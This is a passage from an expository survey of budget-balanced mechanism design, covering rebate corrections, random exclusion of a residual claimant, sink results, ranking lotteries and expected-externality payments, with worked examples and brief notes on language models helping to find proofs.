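add up to (n − 1)S. The group can't use them, because g depends on agent i's own report. It needs an estimate of g for each agent, and the money left over is n − 1 times the average error of these estimates.

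Guo replaces each agent's missing report with one drawn at random from the reports, and averages over the draws. For simplicity, the proof at first allows the draw to include the agent's own report, and corrects for this later. When the three residents value the bridge at 9, 0 and 0, the total equals the cost, so the true shortfall is zero.

- For resident 1, the others' total is 0. Filling in 9 gives no shortfall, and filling in 0 gives a shortfall of 9. Two of the three draws are 0, so the estimate is 6.
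- For residents 2 and 3, the others' total is already 9, so the estimate is 0.

The average estimate is 2, which is 2 too high. The proof uses the fact that the error, meaning the true value minus the estimate, is a known function of the total, so the designer can calculate it at any total without knowing the right one. In the example, the error is −2 at a total of 9 and zero at totals of 0 and 18. The same random draws can therefore estimate the error. This estimate is −2/3 for resident 1 and −4/3 for each of the other two, an average of −1.11. Adding it to the first estimate lowers the average estimate from 2 to 0.89.

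What remains is again a function of the total, so the designer can estimate and correct it too. A third round brings the estimate down to 0.59. Guo proved that after m rounds the error is at most the average report divided by

H_m = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m.

H_m grows without limit, though very slowly, so enough rounds make the error as small as desired relative to the average report.

### Why the corrections converge

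The proof of this bound uses complex analysis, which is rare in mechanism design. The shortfall is a function with a kink at the cost of the project, and Guo writes it as a combination of cosine waves of all frequencies. Averaged over the agents, filling in a missing report amounts to removing one random report from the total and adding another. This leaves the shape of a wave unchanged and multiplies its height by a factor

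q(u) = (average of cos uθ_j)² + (average of sin uθ_j)²,

where u is the frequency and the θ_j are the reports. The factor lies between 0 and 1. Each round of correction multiplies the remaining error in that wave by 1 − q(u), so after m rounds the error is

(1 − q(u))^m.

Waves with q(u) close to zero hardly improve from round to round, so the proof has to show that they matter little. An inequality for bounded analytic functions, the Poisson–Jensen inequality, gives

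(1/π) ∫ −log q(u)/u² du ≤ s/n,

with the integral taken over all positive frequencies. The logarithm is very large when q(u) is close to zero, so the bound limits how much weight such waves can have. Since (1 − q)^m is never more than −log q divided by H_m, the bound on the error follows.

This rule needs two repairs to be usable. Agent i's estimate may use only the other n − 1 reports. This changes each draw by about one part in n, but the m rounds involve many draws, and the total cost is at most 4m·2^m/n times the average report. Guo keeps this cost small by setting m to about half the base-2 logarithm of n.

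The remaining error can have either sign, so the group could still run a deficit. To prevent this, Guo adds a charge proportional to s_{-i} to each agent's payment. The charges add up to the largest deficit the errors could cause, and they at most double the loss. The resulting rule is truthful, treats all agents alike and never runs a deficit. Its ratio is 1 − O(1/log log n), so the loss shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by log log n.

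Language models did much of the mathematical work. Guo set the problem and the target theorem. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, found the repeated correction and a first proof that humans could not read. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Fable 5.1, did not find a proof. Guo then rewrote the argument with AI help in more than twenty passes and checked every line.

### From the limit to actual groups

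Because log log n grows so slowly, the theorem guarantees little for groups of realistic size. After m rounds, the guaranteed ratio is 1 − 2(1/H_m + 4m·2^m/n). Even with the best m, this is above zero only for groups of more than about 10,000 agents. It exceeds one half only when there are more than 100 trillion agents, whereas Guo's 2019 rule already guarantees one half for any group. The new rule's actual worst case may be much better than these figures, since Guo doesn't know whether either term in the formula is tight.

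The rule's payments are also slow to compute exactly, because the number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of n. A randomised version is faster and remains truthful whatever the random draws, but it avoids deficits only on average.

The best possible ratios are known for three to five agents. For six or more, nobody has found a rule that reaches the limits from 2012 or proved that no such rule exists.

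## Leaving one agent out of the decision

With rebates, every decision is efficient but some money is wasted. A group can instead keep all the money and sometimes make a worse decision. It ignores one agent's report, chooses the best decision for the others, charges them their pivot taxes and gives the money to the excluded agent. Economists call this agent the residual claimant because it receives whatever is left over.

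One agent, the residual claimant, receives exactly what the others pay, so the payments sum to zero. Honesty remains a dominant strategy because the others face an ordinary pivot tax computed from only their reports, and the residual claimant's report affects neither the decision nor the taxes.

Green and Laffont discussed such schemes in their 1979 book, including versions in which several agents are left out of the decision and share the money. In 2004, the computer scientist Boi Faltings proposed a version that picks the excluded agent at random.

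### Drawing lots for the car

Suppose the four housemates who value the car at 10, 8, 5 and 4 draw lots to decide who sits out.

| Who sits out | Who gets the car | Tax paid to the agent who sits out | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Agent 2 | Agent 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Agent 3 | Agent 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Agent 4 | Agent 1 | 8 | 10 |

The average total is 9.5 of a possible 10, and the housemates keep all of it, with expected utilities of 3.5 for agent 1 and 2 for each of the others. They would keep 8.5 with Cavallo's rebates and only 2 with the plain pivot tax.

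Whether exclusion loses less than rebates depends on the agents' values. For one item, exclusion loses (v_1 − v_2)/n on average, where v_1 and v_2 are the two highest values, while the Bailey–Cavallo rule loses 2(v_2 − v_3)/n. If the values were 10, 5, 5 and 4, exclusion would lose 1.25 on average and the Bailey–Cavallo rule would lose nothing. When values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the average gap between neighbouring values is 1/(n + 1), so exclusion loses half as much as Bailey–Cavallo on average. With four agents, that is 0.05 instead of 0.10.

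Leaving an agent out makes little sense where exact balance is possible without it. In the courtyard, excluding agent 1 or agent 3 lowers the total value from 13.5 to 10.125, and the average over the three possible exclusions is 11.25. The residual claimant can also do badly. If agent 3 is left out, the lights stay on for 4.5 hours, and the 2.25 it receives in taxes covers little of its loss of 10.125.

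### Choosing who sits out

The group must choose the residual claimant without looking at the reports, because otherwise an agent could misreport to be chosen. Suppose the group left out whoever reported the lowest value for the car, since that agent would rarely win. If everyone were honest, agent 4 would collect 8 and agent 3 would get nothing. But agent 3 could report 3 instead of 5 and collect the 8.

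Nath and Sandholm examined a more careful version, which excludes an agent only if nothing that agent could report would change the decision, and draws lots if there is no such agent. This isn't truthful either, because an agent can influence whether the group finds one. They fixed this by drawing a default agent first and searching only among the others. But if the search succeeds, the group makes the same decision it would have made without the default agent. The repaired rule therefore loses exactly as much as a plain draw, whatever the valuations.

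### Runway slots

Faltings (2006), in *Budget Balance in Social Choice*, gave a reason for not handing the taxes to an outsider. Suppose an airport has two slots, and four airlines value a slot at 10, 8, 3 and 1. An auction gives the slots to the first two airlines, who pay 3 each. If the airport closes a runway and has only one slot to sell, the price rises to 8 and the airport earns 8 instead of 6, so letting it keep the revenue rewards it for bad service.

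If one airline, chosen at random, sits out and receives the others' payments, the slots produce an average value of 15 out of 18, and the airlines keep all of it. If all the airlines took part and paid the airport 6, they would keep 12. Counting the 6 as a loss is fair when measuring how well the airlines do, but the money isn't wasted if the airport needs it.

An airline left out of every decision at an airport gets no slots. Faltings therefore suggested leaving out different agents in different parts of a large problem, so that each agent receives taxes only from decisions it can't influence. The planner has to choose the recipients before anyone reports. If a recipient's report could still affect a decision through neighbouring ones, the planner prevents this by using the solution without the recipient's report at that point.

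### Payments without a residual claimant

In the housemates' draw, agent 3 or agent 4 may collect 8 for doing nothing, and the others may envy them. Guo, Naroditskiy and colleagues, in *Budget-Balanced and Nearly Efficient Randomized Mechanisms*, analysed a variant that spreads the money more evenly. The group still draws lots to decide whose report to ignore, but the draw does not affect anyone's payment. Faltings had proposed the same payments earlier in an unpublished paper and a patent.

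Let t_i^{(j)} be the pivot tax that agent i pays when agent j sits out. Agent i pays

t_i = (1/n) Σ_{j≠i} t_i^{(j)} − (1/n) Σ_{j≠i} t_j^{(i)}.

The first term is the agent's average tax over all draws, counting its tax as zero in the draw where it is left out. The second is 1/n of the taxes the others would pay if it were left out.

| Agent | Tax if 1 sits out | Tax if 2 sits out | Tax if 3 sits out | Tax if 4 sits out | Average tax | Share of taxes collected without it | Payment |
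|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 5 | 8 | 8 | 5.25 | 1.25 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | – | 0 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Sum | 5 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 0 |

The sums cancel because each tax in the grid counts twice, once with a plus sign for the agent in its row and once with a minus sign for the agent who is left out in its column. Faltings describes the taxes as transfers between agents, in which each agent i pays t_i^{(j)}/n to every other agent j.

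The second term is Bailey's rebate, which caused a deficit in the footbridge example. Here the two residents who each receive a rebate of 2/3 also each pay an average tax of 2/3, so the budget balances. The taxes and rebates now come from the same set of decisions, each made without one agent.

Every housemate has the same expected utility as when the excluded agent takes all the money, but honesty and participation are now best only on average over the draw. Agent 1's three-in-four chance of getting the car is worth 7.5, and it pays 4 in every case. If the draw excludes agent 1, it pays 4 for nothing, whereas it would have received 1.25 had it reported zero. When the excluded agent collects the taxes, no draw can make anyone regret an honest report, so honesty is best even for agents who dislike risk. Agents need no beliefs about the others' reports in either version.

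When n agents bid for a single item, the highest bidder pays (n − 2)/n of the second-highest value, the second-highest bidder pays nothing, and everyone else receives 1/n of the second-highest value. Mishra and Sharma proved that for any given way of allocating one item, at most one set of payments is truthful, balanced and the same for agents with equal values. So if a group allocates the car by this lottery, no other payments have all three properties.

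### How much welfare exclusion guarantees

Guo and colleagues proved that random exclusion achieves on average at least (n − 1)/n of the maximum welfare S, as long as no agent has a negative value for any decision. When agent i is excluded, the others choose whatever is best for them, so their total value is at least S − v_i(d*), their total under the efficient decision d*. Agent i's own value for the new decision is not negative, so including it cannot lower the total. These lower bounds sum to nS − S over the n possible exclusions, so their average is (n − 1)S/n.

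Exclusion does no better than this when there is one item and only one agent wants it. The draw excludes that agent with probability 1/n, and the item then goes to someone who doesn't want it.

The proof fails if values can be negative. Suppose two people would gain 1 each from a project and a third would lose 100. The efficient decision is to do nothing. If the third person is left out of the decision, the other two approve the project and the group loses 98, so its average welfare is about −33 instead of zero.

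### A better guarantee for public projects

If welfare again includes the money that the group keeps when it doesn't build, each of the n residents values not building at C/n, where C is the cost, and no values are negative. Guo and colleagues first considered rules that ignore one randomly chosen resident and build if the others' reports total at least some threshold x. Faltings' mechanism sets x at (n − 1)C/n, the sum of the others' cost shares. Any x between (n − 2)C/(n − 1) and C guarantees (n − 1)/n of the maximum welfare, and any other threshold guarantees less.

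All of these rules fail when the other agents all report zero, because the group then doesn't build even if the excluded agent values the project very highly. The remedy is to build with probability 1/(n + 1) regardless of the reports, and otherwise to use the exclusion rule with x = C.

This guarantees n/(n + 1) of the maximum welfare. If the residents' values total less than C, they should not build. The exclusion rule never does so in that case, so the group keeps the full C with probability n/(n + 1). If the values total s, which is at least C, building regardless achieves all of s and the exclusion rule achieves at least (n − 1)/n of it. The weighted average is

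1/(n + 1) + n/(n + 1) · (n − 1)/n = n/(n + 1).

No other mixture of thresholds does better. Let q be the probability that the group builds when all the reports it looks at are zero. If nobody wants the project, the group loses a share q of the possible welfare on average. If one agent has an enormous value and the others have none, the group loses nearly everything when that agent is left out and the project isn't built, which happens with probability (1 − q)/n. Raising q increases the first loss and reduces the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when q = (1 − q)/n, which gives q = 1/(n + 1).

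The guarantee is 3/4 for three residents and 0.99 for a hundred, compared with limits of 2/3 and about 0.92 for efficient rules without a deficit. Guo and colleagues also showed that a group can match the pivot tax's guarantee of 1/n without payments by building whenever at least one member votes in favour. But the lottery's guarantees are averages over the draw. If one of three residents values a bridge that costs 9 at 27 and the other two don't want it, the mixed rule delivers 22.5 on average, but only 9 if the draw is unfavourable.

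### Why a rule without lotteries must ignore someone

A group that won't accept a decision that depends on a random draw can leave out the same agent every time. Nath and Sandholm proved that, under fairly general conditions, a deterministic rule that is dominant-strategy truthful and exactly balanced must completely ignore at least one agent's report. The conditions are that the group chooses among at least three options, each agent may value each option at any amount within a fixed range, and the rule doesn't favour an option because of its name. Nath and Sandholm call the ignored agent a sink because the money goes to it.

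The proof starts from a result by Debasis Mishra and Arunava Sen. Under these conditions, a truthful rule must choose the option that maximises a weighted sum of the reported values, Σ_i w_i m_i(d), where no weight is negative. An agent with a positive weight pays

h_i(m_{-i}) − (1/w_i) Σ_{j≠i} w_j m_j(d*).

It remains to show that the budget can't balance if all the weights are positive. Take two agents. Fix agent 2's report, and let agent 1 switch between one report that leads to option A and another that leads to option B. The payments must sum to zero in both cases. Subtracting one equation from the other removes h_1, which depends only on agent 2's report. What is left says that

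(w_2/w_1) · (m_2(A) − m_2(B))

equals an expression that depends only on agent 1's reports. But agent 2 can raise its value for A a little without changing either decision, and the equation then fails. For larger groups, the proof eliminates the other agents' h terms one after another, much as the alternating sum does.

The result depends on each of its assumptions. With only two options, an odd number of people can take a majority vote, which is truthful and balanced and ignores nobody. With three options, they can vote between the first two and never consider the third, but this rule treats options differently based on their labels. If the valuations have a special form, as in the courtyard example, exact balance is possible without ignoring anyone. And if the group draws lots to decide whom to ignore, nobody has to be left out every time.

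The best deterministic rule under these conditions ignores exactly one agent, the sink, and weights all the others equally. In the worst case, the sink strongly prefers one option and everyone else slightly prefers another, so the group loses almost M, the width of the range of possible values. If friends value films at anything from −5 to 5 dollars, M is 10 dollars. The worst-case loss is the same for ten friends as for a thousand, but the loss per person falls from about a dollar to about a cent. Ignoring a second agent would double the loss. Nath and Sandholm measure inefficiency as the worst-case loss divided by nM, where n is the number of agents, which gives 1/n for this rule. They proved that no other deterministic rule with these properties does better.

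Even if the group may waste some money, the loss per agent of any deterministic truthful rule falls no faster than in proportion to 1/n. This holds when the loss is measured as a fixed weighted average of the lost value and the budget imbalance, and the range of values is very wide.

### Does a random draw help?

Choosing the sink at random improves the average over many decisions, but the worst case depends on the number of options. Nath and Sandholm showed that if there are more options than agents, no rule that randomly chooses one sink has a worst-case inefficiency below 1/n. With two options, choosing the sink uniformly at random roughly halves the worst-case inefficiency.

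Rules that don't rely on a sink can probably do even better. For two agents and two options, any truthful rule that picks a sink at random has a worst-case expected loss of at least M/2. Nath and Sandholm used a computer to search for the best balanced rule of any kind, with each agent's values restricted to a grid. As the grid became finer, the lower bound on the loss rose above 0.2M but appeared to settle well below M/2. They didn't find a rule that achieves this bound on the full range of values.

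They also tested the random sink on real preferences, using 20 million film ratings from the MovieLens website and ratings of 100 jokes by about 25,000 people. For random groups of 10 people, the expected inefficiency was about a fifth of the worst-case bound, and for groups of 210 it was almost a hundredth of the bound. The inefficiency itself fell from about 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent. The test conditions favour the random sink more than real life would, for two reasons. People pay nothing to give a rating, so ratings don't measure what they would pay. Most people had rated only some of the items, and the researchers filled the gaps with random draws from other people's ratings of the same item, which makes strong shared tastes rarer.

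### Better lotteries for a single item

Guo and colleagues left open whether a randomised rule could lose less than 1/n. For one item, Mishra and Sharma's ranking rules do. A ranking rule gives the item to the agent with the kth-highest value with a fixed probability π_k. They proved that balanced and truthful payments that treat equals equally exist if and only if

Σ_{k=1}^{n} (−1)^k C(n − 1, k − 1) π_k = 0.

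Random exclusion is one solution. The highest bidder gets the item unless it sits out, in which case the second-highest bidder gets it, so π_1 = 1 − 1/n and π_2 = 1/n. The first two terms of the sum are then −(n − 1)/n and (n − 1)/n, and the rest are zero, so the sum is zero.

With ten agents, the weights on the first four ranks are −1, 9, −36 and 84. Exclusion uses the weight of 9 to balance the highest bidder's term, which takes a probability of 0.1 for the second-highest bidder. The weight of 84 makes it possible to do this with much less, by giving the fourth-highest bidder a small chance. Truthfulness limits how far the designer can exploit this, because a higher report must never lower an agent's chance of winning. The second- and third-highest bidders must therefore have at least as good a chance as the fourth. The best solution gives each of the three a chance of 1/60 and the highest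 bidder 95 per cent, since

−0.95 + (9 − 36 + 84)/60 = 0.

Exclusion would give the highest bidder only 90 per cent. In general, the best ranking rule divides the small remaining chance equally among the agents ranked 2 to ℓ, where ℓ is even, and gives the highest bidder

π_1 = 1 − (ℓ − 1)/(C(n − 2, ℓ − 1) + ℓ).

With nine or more agents, ℓ is the largest even number not above (n + 1)/2.

| Agents | ℓ | Highest bidder's chance, best ranking rule | Highest bidder's chance, random exclusion |
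|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 7 | 2 | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| 9 | 4 | 92.3% | 88.9% |
| 10 | 4 | 95% | 90% |
| 14 | 6 | 99.4% | 92.9% |
| 17 | 8 | 99.9% | 94.1% |

These percentages are also the share of the maximum welfare that each rule guarantees, because in the worst case only the highest bidder values the item. Random exclusion would need about a hundred agents to reach 99 per cent, which the best ranking rule exceeds with 14. With fewer than eight agents, random exclusion is the best ranking rule, so the four housemates can't do better with another ranking rule. Mishra and Sharma don't know whether a rule that uses more than the agents' ranks could do better.

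### Two agents

Excluding one agent does not work when there are only two, because the remaining agent gets the item for free. The only ranking rule that balances the budget assigns the item by coin toss. If one agent already owns the item and the other might buy it, every balanced and truthful rule that leaves neither worse off is equivalent to a posted price, possibly drawn at random. An outsider sets the price without seeing the reports, and the agents trade if both accept it.

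Whether the traders would do better with a rule that burns some money depends on the distribution of values and on whether the rule may use a lottery. Drexl and Kleiner (2015), in *Optimal Private Good Allocation*, found that among deterministic truthful rules, a balanced one is best for the traders if the distributions of values have an increasing hazard rate. Requiring balance then makes them no worse off than requiring truthfulness alone. An increasing hazard rate means that the chance of a value lying just above some level, given that it is at least that high, rises with the level, as it does for uniform values. But *The Power and Limits of Money Burning in Bilateral Trade* (2026) constructs truthful rules that, by burning some money, avoid a limitation shared by all mixtures of posted prices.

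### Can a computer find the best balanced rule?

Nath and Sandholm's theorem identifies the best deterministic rule when agents can have any values in a range. If each agent has only a short list of possible valuations, other rules may work, such as the fixed payment of 3 between two agents who can value an item only at 0 or 10. A computer could search for the best rule in such a case, an approach called automated mechanism design.

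If the rule may use lotteries, the best one can be found quickly by linear programming. The unknowns are the probability of each decision and the payment of each agent for each profile of reports, and truthfulness, balance and expected welfare are all linear in them. A deterministic rule requires every probability to be 0 or 1, which makes the problem an integer program, and these can take very long to solve. *Complexity of Mechanism Design* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2014) had shown the same contrast for settings without payments, where finding the best deterministic rule is NP-complete and finding the best randomised rule is easy.

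Conitzer (2026), in *Open problem*, asked whether an algorithm can find the best deterministic balanced rule in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Conitzer first posed the question in 2015 at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing. The problem is now known to be NP-hard, so no such algorithm exists unless P = NP.

OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced the first proof. Conitzer had tried the same model on the question but made only partial progress, according to *More on AI and math*. Conitzer writes in *Even more on AI and math* that a colleague, Ryan O'Donnell, suggested that the model look for a hardness proof first, and it found one in a single run of nearly an hour. That proof takes more than seven pages, and Conitzer found it so hard to follow that writing a new one seemed easier. Conitzer's own proof takes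 two pages and gives a slightly stronger result.

NP-hardness concerns the hardest cases, so a group with few members and few possible valuations may still be able to compute its best deterministic rule. The 2026 proofs settle only the main question, not the several variants that Conitzer also listed as open.

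## Passing on expected externalities

Leaving an agent out balances the budget but sometimes produces the wrong decision. If honesty only has to be best on average, a group can have both the efficient decision and an exactly balanced budget, whatever form the valuations take. Kenneth Arrow published the method in 1979, as did Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet. It pays each agent the value that the others can expect to get given that agent's report, whereas a Groves payment gives the agent the value that the others get from the decision.

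The designer computes this expected value from the probability distribution of the other agents' valuations, not from their actual reports, so it depends only on the report of the agent who causes the externality. The designer can therefore charge it, unlike a realised tax, to any other agent without giving that agent a reason to change its own report.

### The two formulas

Suppose that the designer and the agents all know the probability of each possible valuation, and that the valuations are independent, so an agent's own valuation tells it nothing about the others'. The expected externality of agent i's report is

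ξ_i(m_i) = E[Σ_{j≠i} v_j(d*)],

where d* is the efficient decision when agent i reports m_i and the others are honest, and the average runs over the others' possible valuations. In a ring, each agent receives its own ξ and pays the next agent's:

t_i = −ξ_i(m_i) + ξ_{i+1}(m_{i+1}).

The agents can also split each payment equally, so that everyone pays 1/(n − 1) of every other agent's ξ:

t_i = −ξ_i(m_i) + (1/(n − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} ξ_j(m_j).

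Both versions balance at every profile of reports, because the other agents together pay exactly the ξ that each agent receives.

To see why honesty is best on average, suppose the others are honest. Agent i's expected utility is then

E[v_i(d*) + Σ_{j≠i} v_j(d*)]

minus its share of the other agents' ξ's, which its report doesn't affect. As under a Groves payment, an honest report maximises the sum in brackets whatever valuations the others have, so it also maximises the average. The argument never uses the form of the valuations, and it works for two agents, who can almost never balance a Groves payment.

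### The courtyard

Let each neighbour's favourite level be 0, 3 or 6 hours with equal probability, independently of the others. If agent i reports θ and the other two favourites add up to s, the lights stay on for (θ + s)/3 hours, and the other two together get a value of (2s² + sθ − θ²)/9. The average of s is 6 and the average of s² is 48, so

ξ(θ) = (96 + 6θ − θ²)/9.

This is 10.67 for a report of 0 or 6 and 11.67 for a report of 3. The payments for θ = (6, 3, 0) follow.

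| Agent | Value at y = 3 | ξ | Payment, ring | Payment, equal shares | Utility, ring | Utility, equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (θ = 6) | 13.5 | 10.67 | 1 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 13 |
| 2 (θ = 3) | 4.5 | 11.67 | −1 | −1 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 3 (θ = 0) | −4.5 | 10.67 | 0 | 0.5 | −4.5 | −5 |
| Sum | 13.5 | 33 | 0 | 0 | 13.5 | 13.5 |

The formula is easier to interpret as ξ(θ) = (105 − (θ − 3)²)/9. Apart from a constant, each agent pays (θ − 3)²/9, which grows with the distance between its report and the expected favourite of three hours. The pivot tax in the courtyard has the same form, but uses the distance to the average of the other two agents' actual reports.

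If agent 1 reports r when its favourite is 6, its expected utility falls by (r − 6)²/6, which is 1.5 for a report of 3 and 6 for a report of 0.

### The housemates' car

The car is a better test of this method than the courtyard, because only the car requires it to balance the budget. Suppose the four housemates' values are independent and uniform between 0 and 10. Apart from a constant, a housemate who reports v now pays their expected pivot tax, 7.5 · (v/10)⁴, which the other three share equally.

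| Agent | Value | Expected pivot tax | Payment | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7.50 | 6.26 | 3.74 |
| 2 | 8 | 3.07 | 0.35 | −0.35 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.47 | −3.12 | 3.12 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.19 | −3.49 | 3.49 |
| Sum | | 11.23 | 0 | 10 |

The housemate who values the car most gets it and no money leaves the house, but honesty is no longer a dominant strategy. Agent 2 pays 0.35 without getting the car. If it had known that agent 1's value was 10, it would have reported zero and received 2.72. The scheme therefore works only if the housemates don't learn each other's values before they report.

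### From balance on average to exact balance

The same idea applies to many other rules. Tilman Börgers and Peter Norman proved in 2009 that, with independent valuations, a rule whose budget balances on average can be turned into one that balances at every profile, without changing the decision or what any agent expects to pay. *Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets* (2026) gives a proof for its own setting, which starts with a fixed rebate.

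With even odds, the pivot taxes in the courtyard example raise 3 on average, so each neighbour first receives a fixed rebate of 1. This is roughly Clarke's plan of paying out the expected surplus in advance.

The next step replaces each agent's payment with T_i(m_i), the average payment given its report m_i. *Second-Best Trade Is Half Efficient in Multidimensional Markets* (2026) shows that this leaves both incentives and willingness to take part unchanged, because an agent who doesn't know the other reports cares only about the average. In the courtyard, the average pivot tax is 1.33 for a report of 0 or 6 and 0.33 for a report of 3. After the rebate, the three neighbours' values of T_i are 0.33, −0.67 and 0.33.

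These still don't sum to zero at every profile. The last step makes the other agents cover each agent's deviation from its own average:

t_i = T_i(m_i) − (1/(n − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} (T_j(m_j) − E[T_j]).

The T's cancel when we add up the payments, leaving the sum of the averages E[T_j], which is zero. The subtracted terms also average zero from agent i's point of view, so agent i's expected payment is still T_i. In the courtyard example, the payments are 0.5, −1 and 0.5, the same as the equal-shares payments.

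With this result, a designer can tell whether exact balance is compatible with honesty on average and voluntary participation from the average surplus alone. But the guarantee covers only what agents expect when they report. *Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets* points out that the corrected payments can leave an agent worse off once the others' reports are in, as happens to agent 2 in the car example.

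### If the odds are wrong

The designer needs the odds to compute ξ, and the agents must agree with them. Suppose the neighbours may report any number of hours and the designer uses the charge (m_i − 3)²/9. If agent i believes that the others' reports average μ, its best report is

m_i = θ_i + 2(3 − μ)/3.

An agent who expects an average of 4.5 therefore reports one hour less than its favourite. If every neighbour believes that favourites average 4.5 and allows for the others underreporting too, each reports 0.6 hours too little, so the lights go off 36 minutes early and the group loses 0.54 in value. The budget still balances, because balance doesn't depend on the probabilities.

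Gaps between the possible reports give some protection against misreporting. If the neighbours may report only 0, 3 or 6, they can't shift their reports slightly, and honesty remains best as long as μ is between 0.75 and 5.25.

The agents must also expect each other to be honest, which experiments give some reason to doubt. In one game, players pick numbers between 0 and 100, and the number closest to half the average wins. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to pick zero. In the "level-k" model, a level-0 player picks at random, a level-1 player responds to level-0 players by picking 25, and a level-2 player responds to level-1 players by picking 12.5. *The expected externality mechanism in a level-k environment* applies this model to the expected-externality payments.

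The payments are safe against such reasoning in the courtyard because the odds happen to be even. A level-1 neighbour expects the others to report 0, 3 or 6 at random, which is also how honest reports are distributed, so it reports honestly, and so does everyone at a higher level. If most neighbours preferred short evenings and the designer centred the charge on one hour, a level-1 neighbour who still expected random reports averaging three hours would want to report 80 minutes less than its favourite length.

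### If the valuations are correlated

The formula also assumes that the neighbours' favourites are independent. Suppose instead that half the time all three neighbours have the same favourite, and otherwise their favourites are independent. A neighbour who wants six hours then has reason to think that the others do too, and that they would get a lot of value from the lights. If the designer computes ξ from the beliefs that go with each report, ξ is 10.33 for a report of 3 and 23.33 for a report of 6. A neighbour whose favourite is 3 can gain 13 by claiming 6, and loses only 0.5 on average from the extra light. The higher payment reflects the greater value that the others get from the lights, which the report predicts but does not cause.

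D'Aspremont, Crémer and Gérard-Varet (2004), in *Balanced Bayesian Mechanisms*, found exactly which beliefs allow a designer to balance the budget of every Bayesian truthful rule. Their "condition C" requires that the designer can collect any sum from the agents, even one that varies with their reports, without giving anyone a reason to lie. With three or more agents and finitely many types (possible kinds of private information), the condition holds for nearly all beliefs (an open and dense set). With two agents, it holds only if their types are independent.

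One agent whose type is unrelated to the others' is enough to return the pivot taxes in full. Suppose neighbours 1 and 2 are sisters whose favourites coincide half the time and are otherwise independent, while neighbour 3 is unrelated to them. The group charges pivot taxes, which total 4.5 at θ = (6, 3, 0). It then computes the surplus it would expect if it knew only neighbour 3's report, which is 3 when that report is 0. Each sister receives half of this, and neighbour 3 receives the remaining 1.5 of the taxes. The net payments are 0.75, −1.5 and 0.75, which sum to zero.

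Neighbour 3 always receives the actual surplus minus the expected surplus, a difference that averages zero whatever neighbour 3 reports. The sisters' refunds depend only on neighbour 3's report. The rule therefore gives nobody a new reason to lie.

If every agent's type is informative about the others' types, the designer can use bets instead. A neighbour who wants six hours, and so expects the others to want a lot of light, will accept a bet on high reports that a neighbour who wants none would refuse. D'Aspremont and colleagues show that for nearly all beliefs of three or more agents, some balanced bets make honesty strictly best. The designer can make these bets large enough to outweigh any other motive, and so can carry out any decision rule, even an inefficient one. Where some types share the same beliefs and others don't, *Bayesian implementation, efficiency, and independence classes*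 (d'Aspremont and Crémer, 2024) uses expected-externality payments to keep an agent from lying among types with the same beliefs, and bets to keep it from claiming a type with different ones.

These results are weaker in practice than they look, because the bets require risk-neutral agents and precise knowledge of how beliefs vary with types. The bets can also be very large if beliefs differ only a little.

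### Who expects to gain

In the courtyard example, if favourites of 0, 3 and 6 are equally likely, a neighbour with a favourite of 0, 3 or 6 expects a utility of −3, 4.5 or 15 under the equal-shares payments. As with the pivot tax, whether a neighbour wants to take part depends on what happens if they stay out. If the other two would decide without them, they would expect −6, 3 or 12, so every type prefers to join. If staying out means no lights and no payments, a neighbour who wants no light refuses to join.

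Signing early can solve this problem. Before the neighbours know their own favourites, each expects a utility of 5.5, the average of the three figures, so they would all sign an agreement that bound them later. D'Aspremont and colleagues mention that the parties to joint research ventures, agreements to reduce pollution and contracts between a firm and its suppliers often sign before they learn their private information.

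The housemates do better, because a housemate with value v expects a gain of 1.5 + 2.5 · (v/10)⁴, which is always positive. Even if they would otherwise take turns, each having the car every fourth Friday, every housemate would expect to gain at least 0.32 by taking part. The result is very different when one person owns the item.

### A buyer and a seller

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied one seller who owns an object and one buyer. Suppose the seller's value c and the buyer's value v are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, so that they should trade whenever v is above c. The buyer's expected externality is −v²/2, because the seller gives up an object worth c whenever c is below v. The seller's is (1 − c²)/2. The buyer therefore pays the seller

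(v² + 1 − c²)/2,

even if no trade takes place. The decision is efficient, honesty is best on average and the budget balances, but a buyer with value v expects a utility of v²/2 − 1/3. Any buyer with a value below about 0.82 expects to lose and would rather stay away.

The seller expects at least 1/6, so it could pay the buyer a fixed sum of up to 1/6 and still be willing to take part. A buyer with a value of zero would need 1/3 to take part. An outsider would have to contribute the missing 1/6, which equals the whole expected gain from trade.

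No other payments can do better. If honest reporting maximizes each trader's expected utility, a buyer's expected utility must rise with its value at a rate equal to the buyer's probability of getting the object. The decision rule fixes this probability, so it also fixes every type's expected utility up to a constant. The same is true for the seller. Payments can only shift a trader's expected utility by the same amount for all types, so they cannot help the reluctant types alone.

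In general, the smallest subsidy is

∫ (1 − F_B(t)) F_S(t) dt,

where F_B(t) and F_S(t) are the probabilities that the buyer's and the seller's value is at most t. This is positive whenever the two ranges of values overlap and every value in each range is possible. So no rule for two such traders can be efficient, Bayesian truthful, voluntary and free of subsidies.

The theorem depends on values having no gaps. Suppose the seller's value is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3, each equally likely. A fixed price of 2 gives the efficient result, because both sides accept it exactly when the seller's value is 1 and the buyer's is 3. The theorem also depends on quasi-linear utility. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, showed that when richer people are willing to pay more for the object, efficient trade is possible if the traders' utility doesn't respond too strongly to their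 private information.

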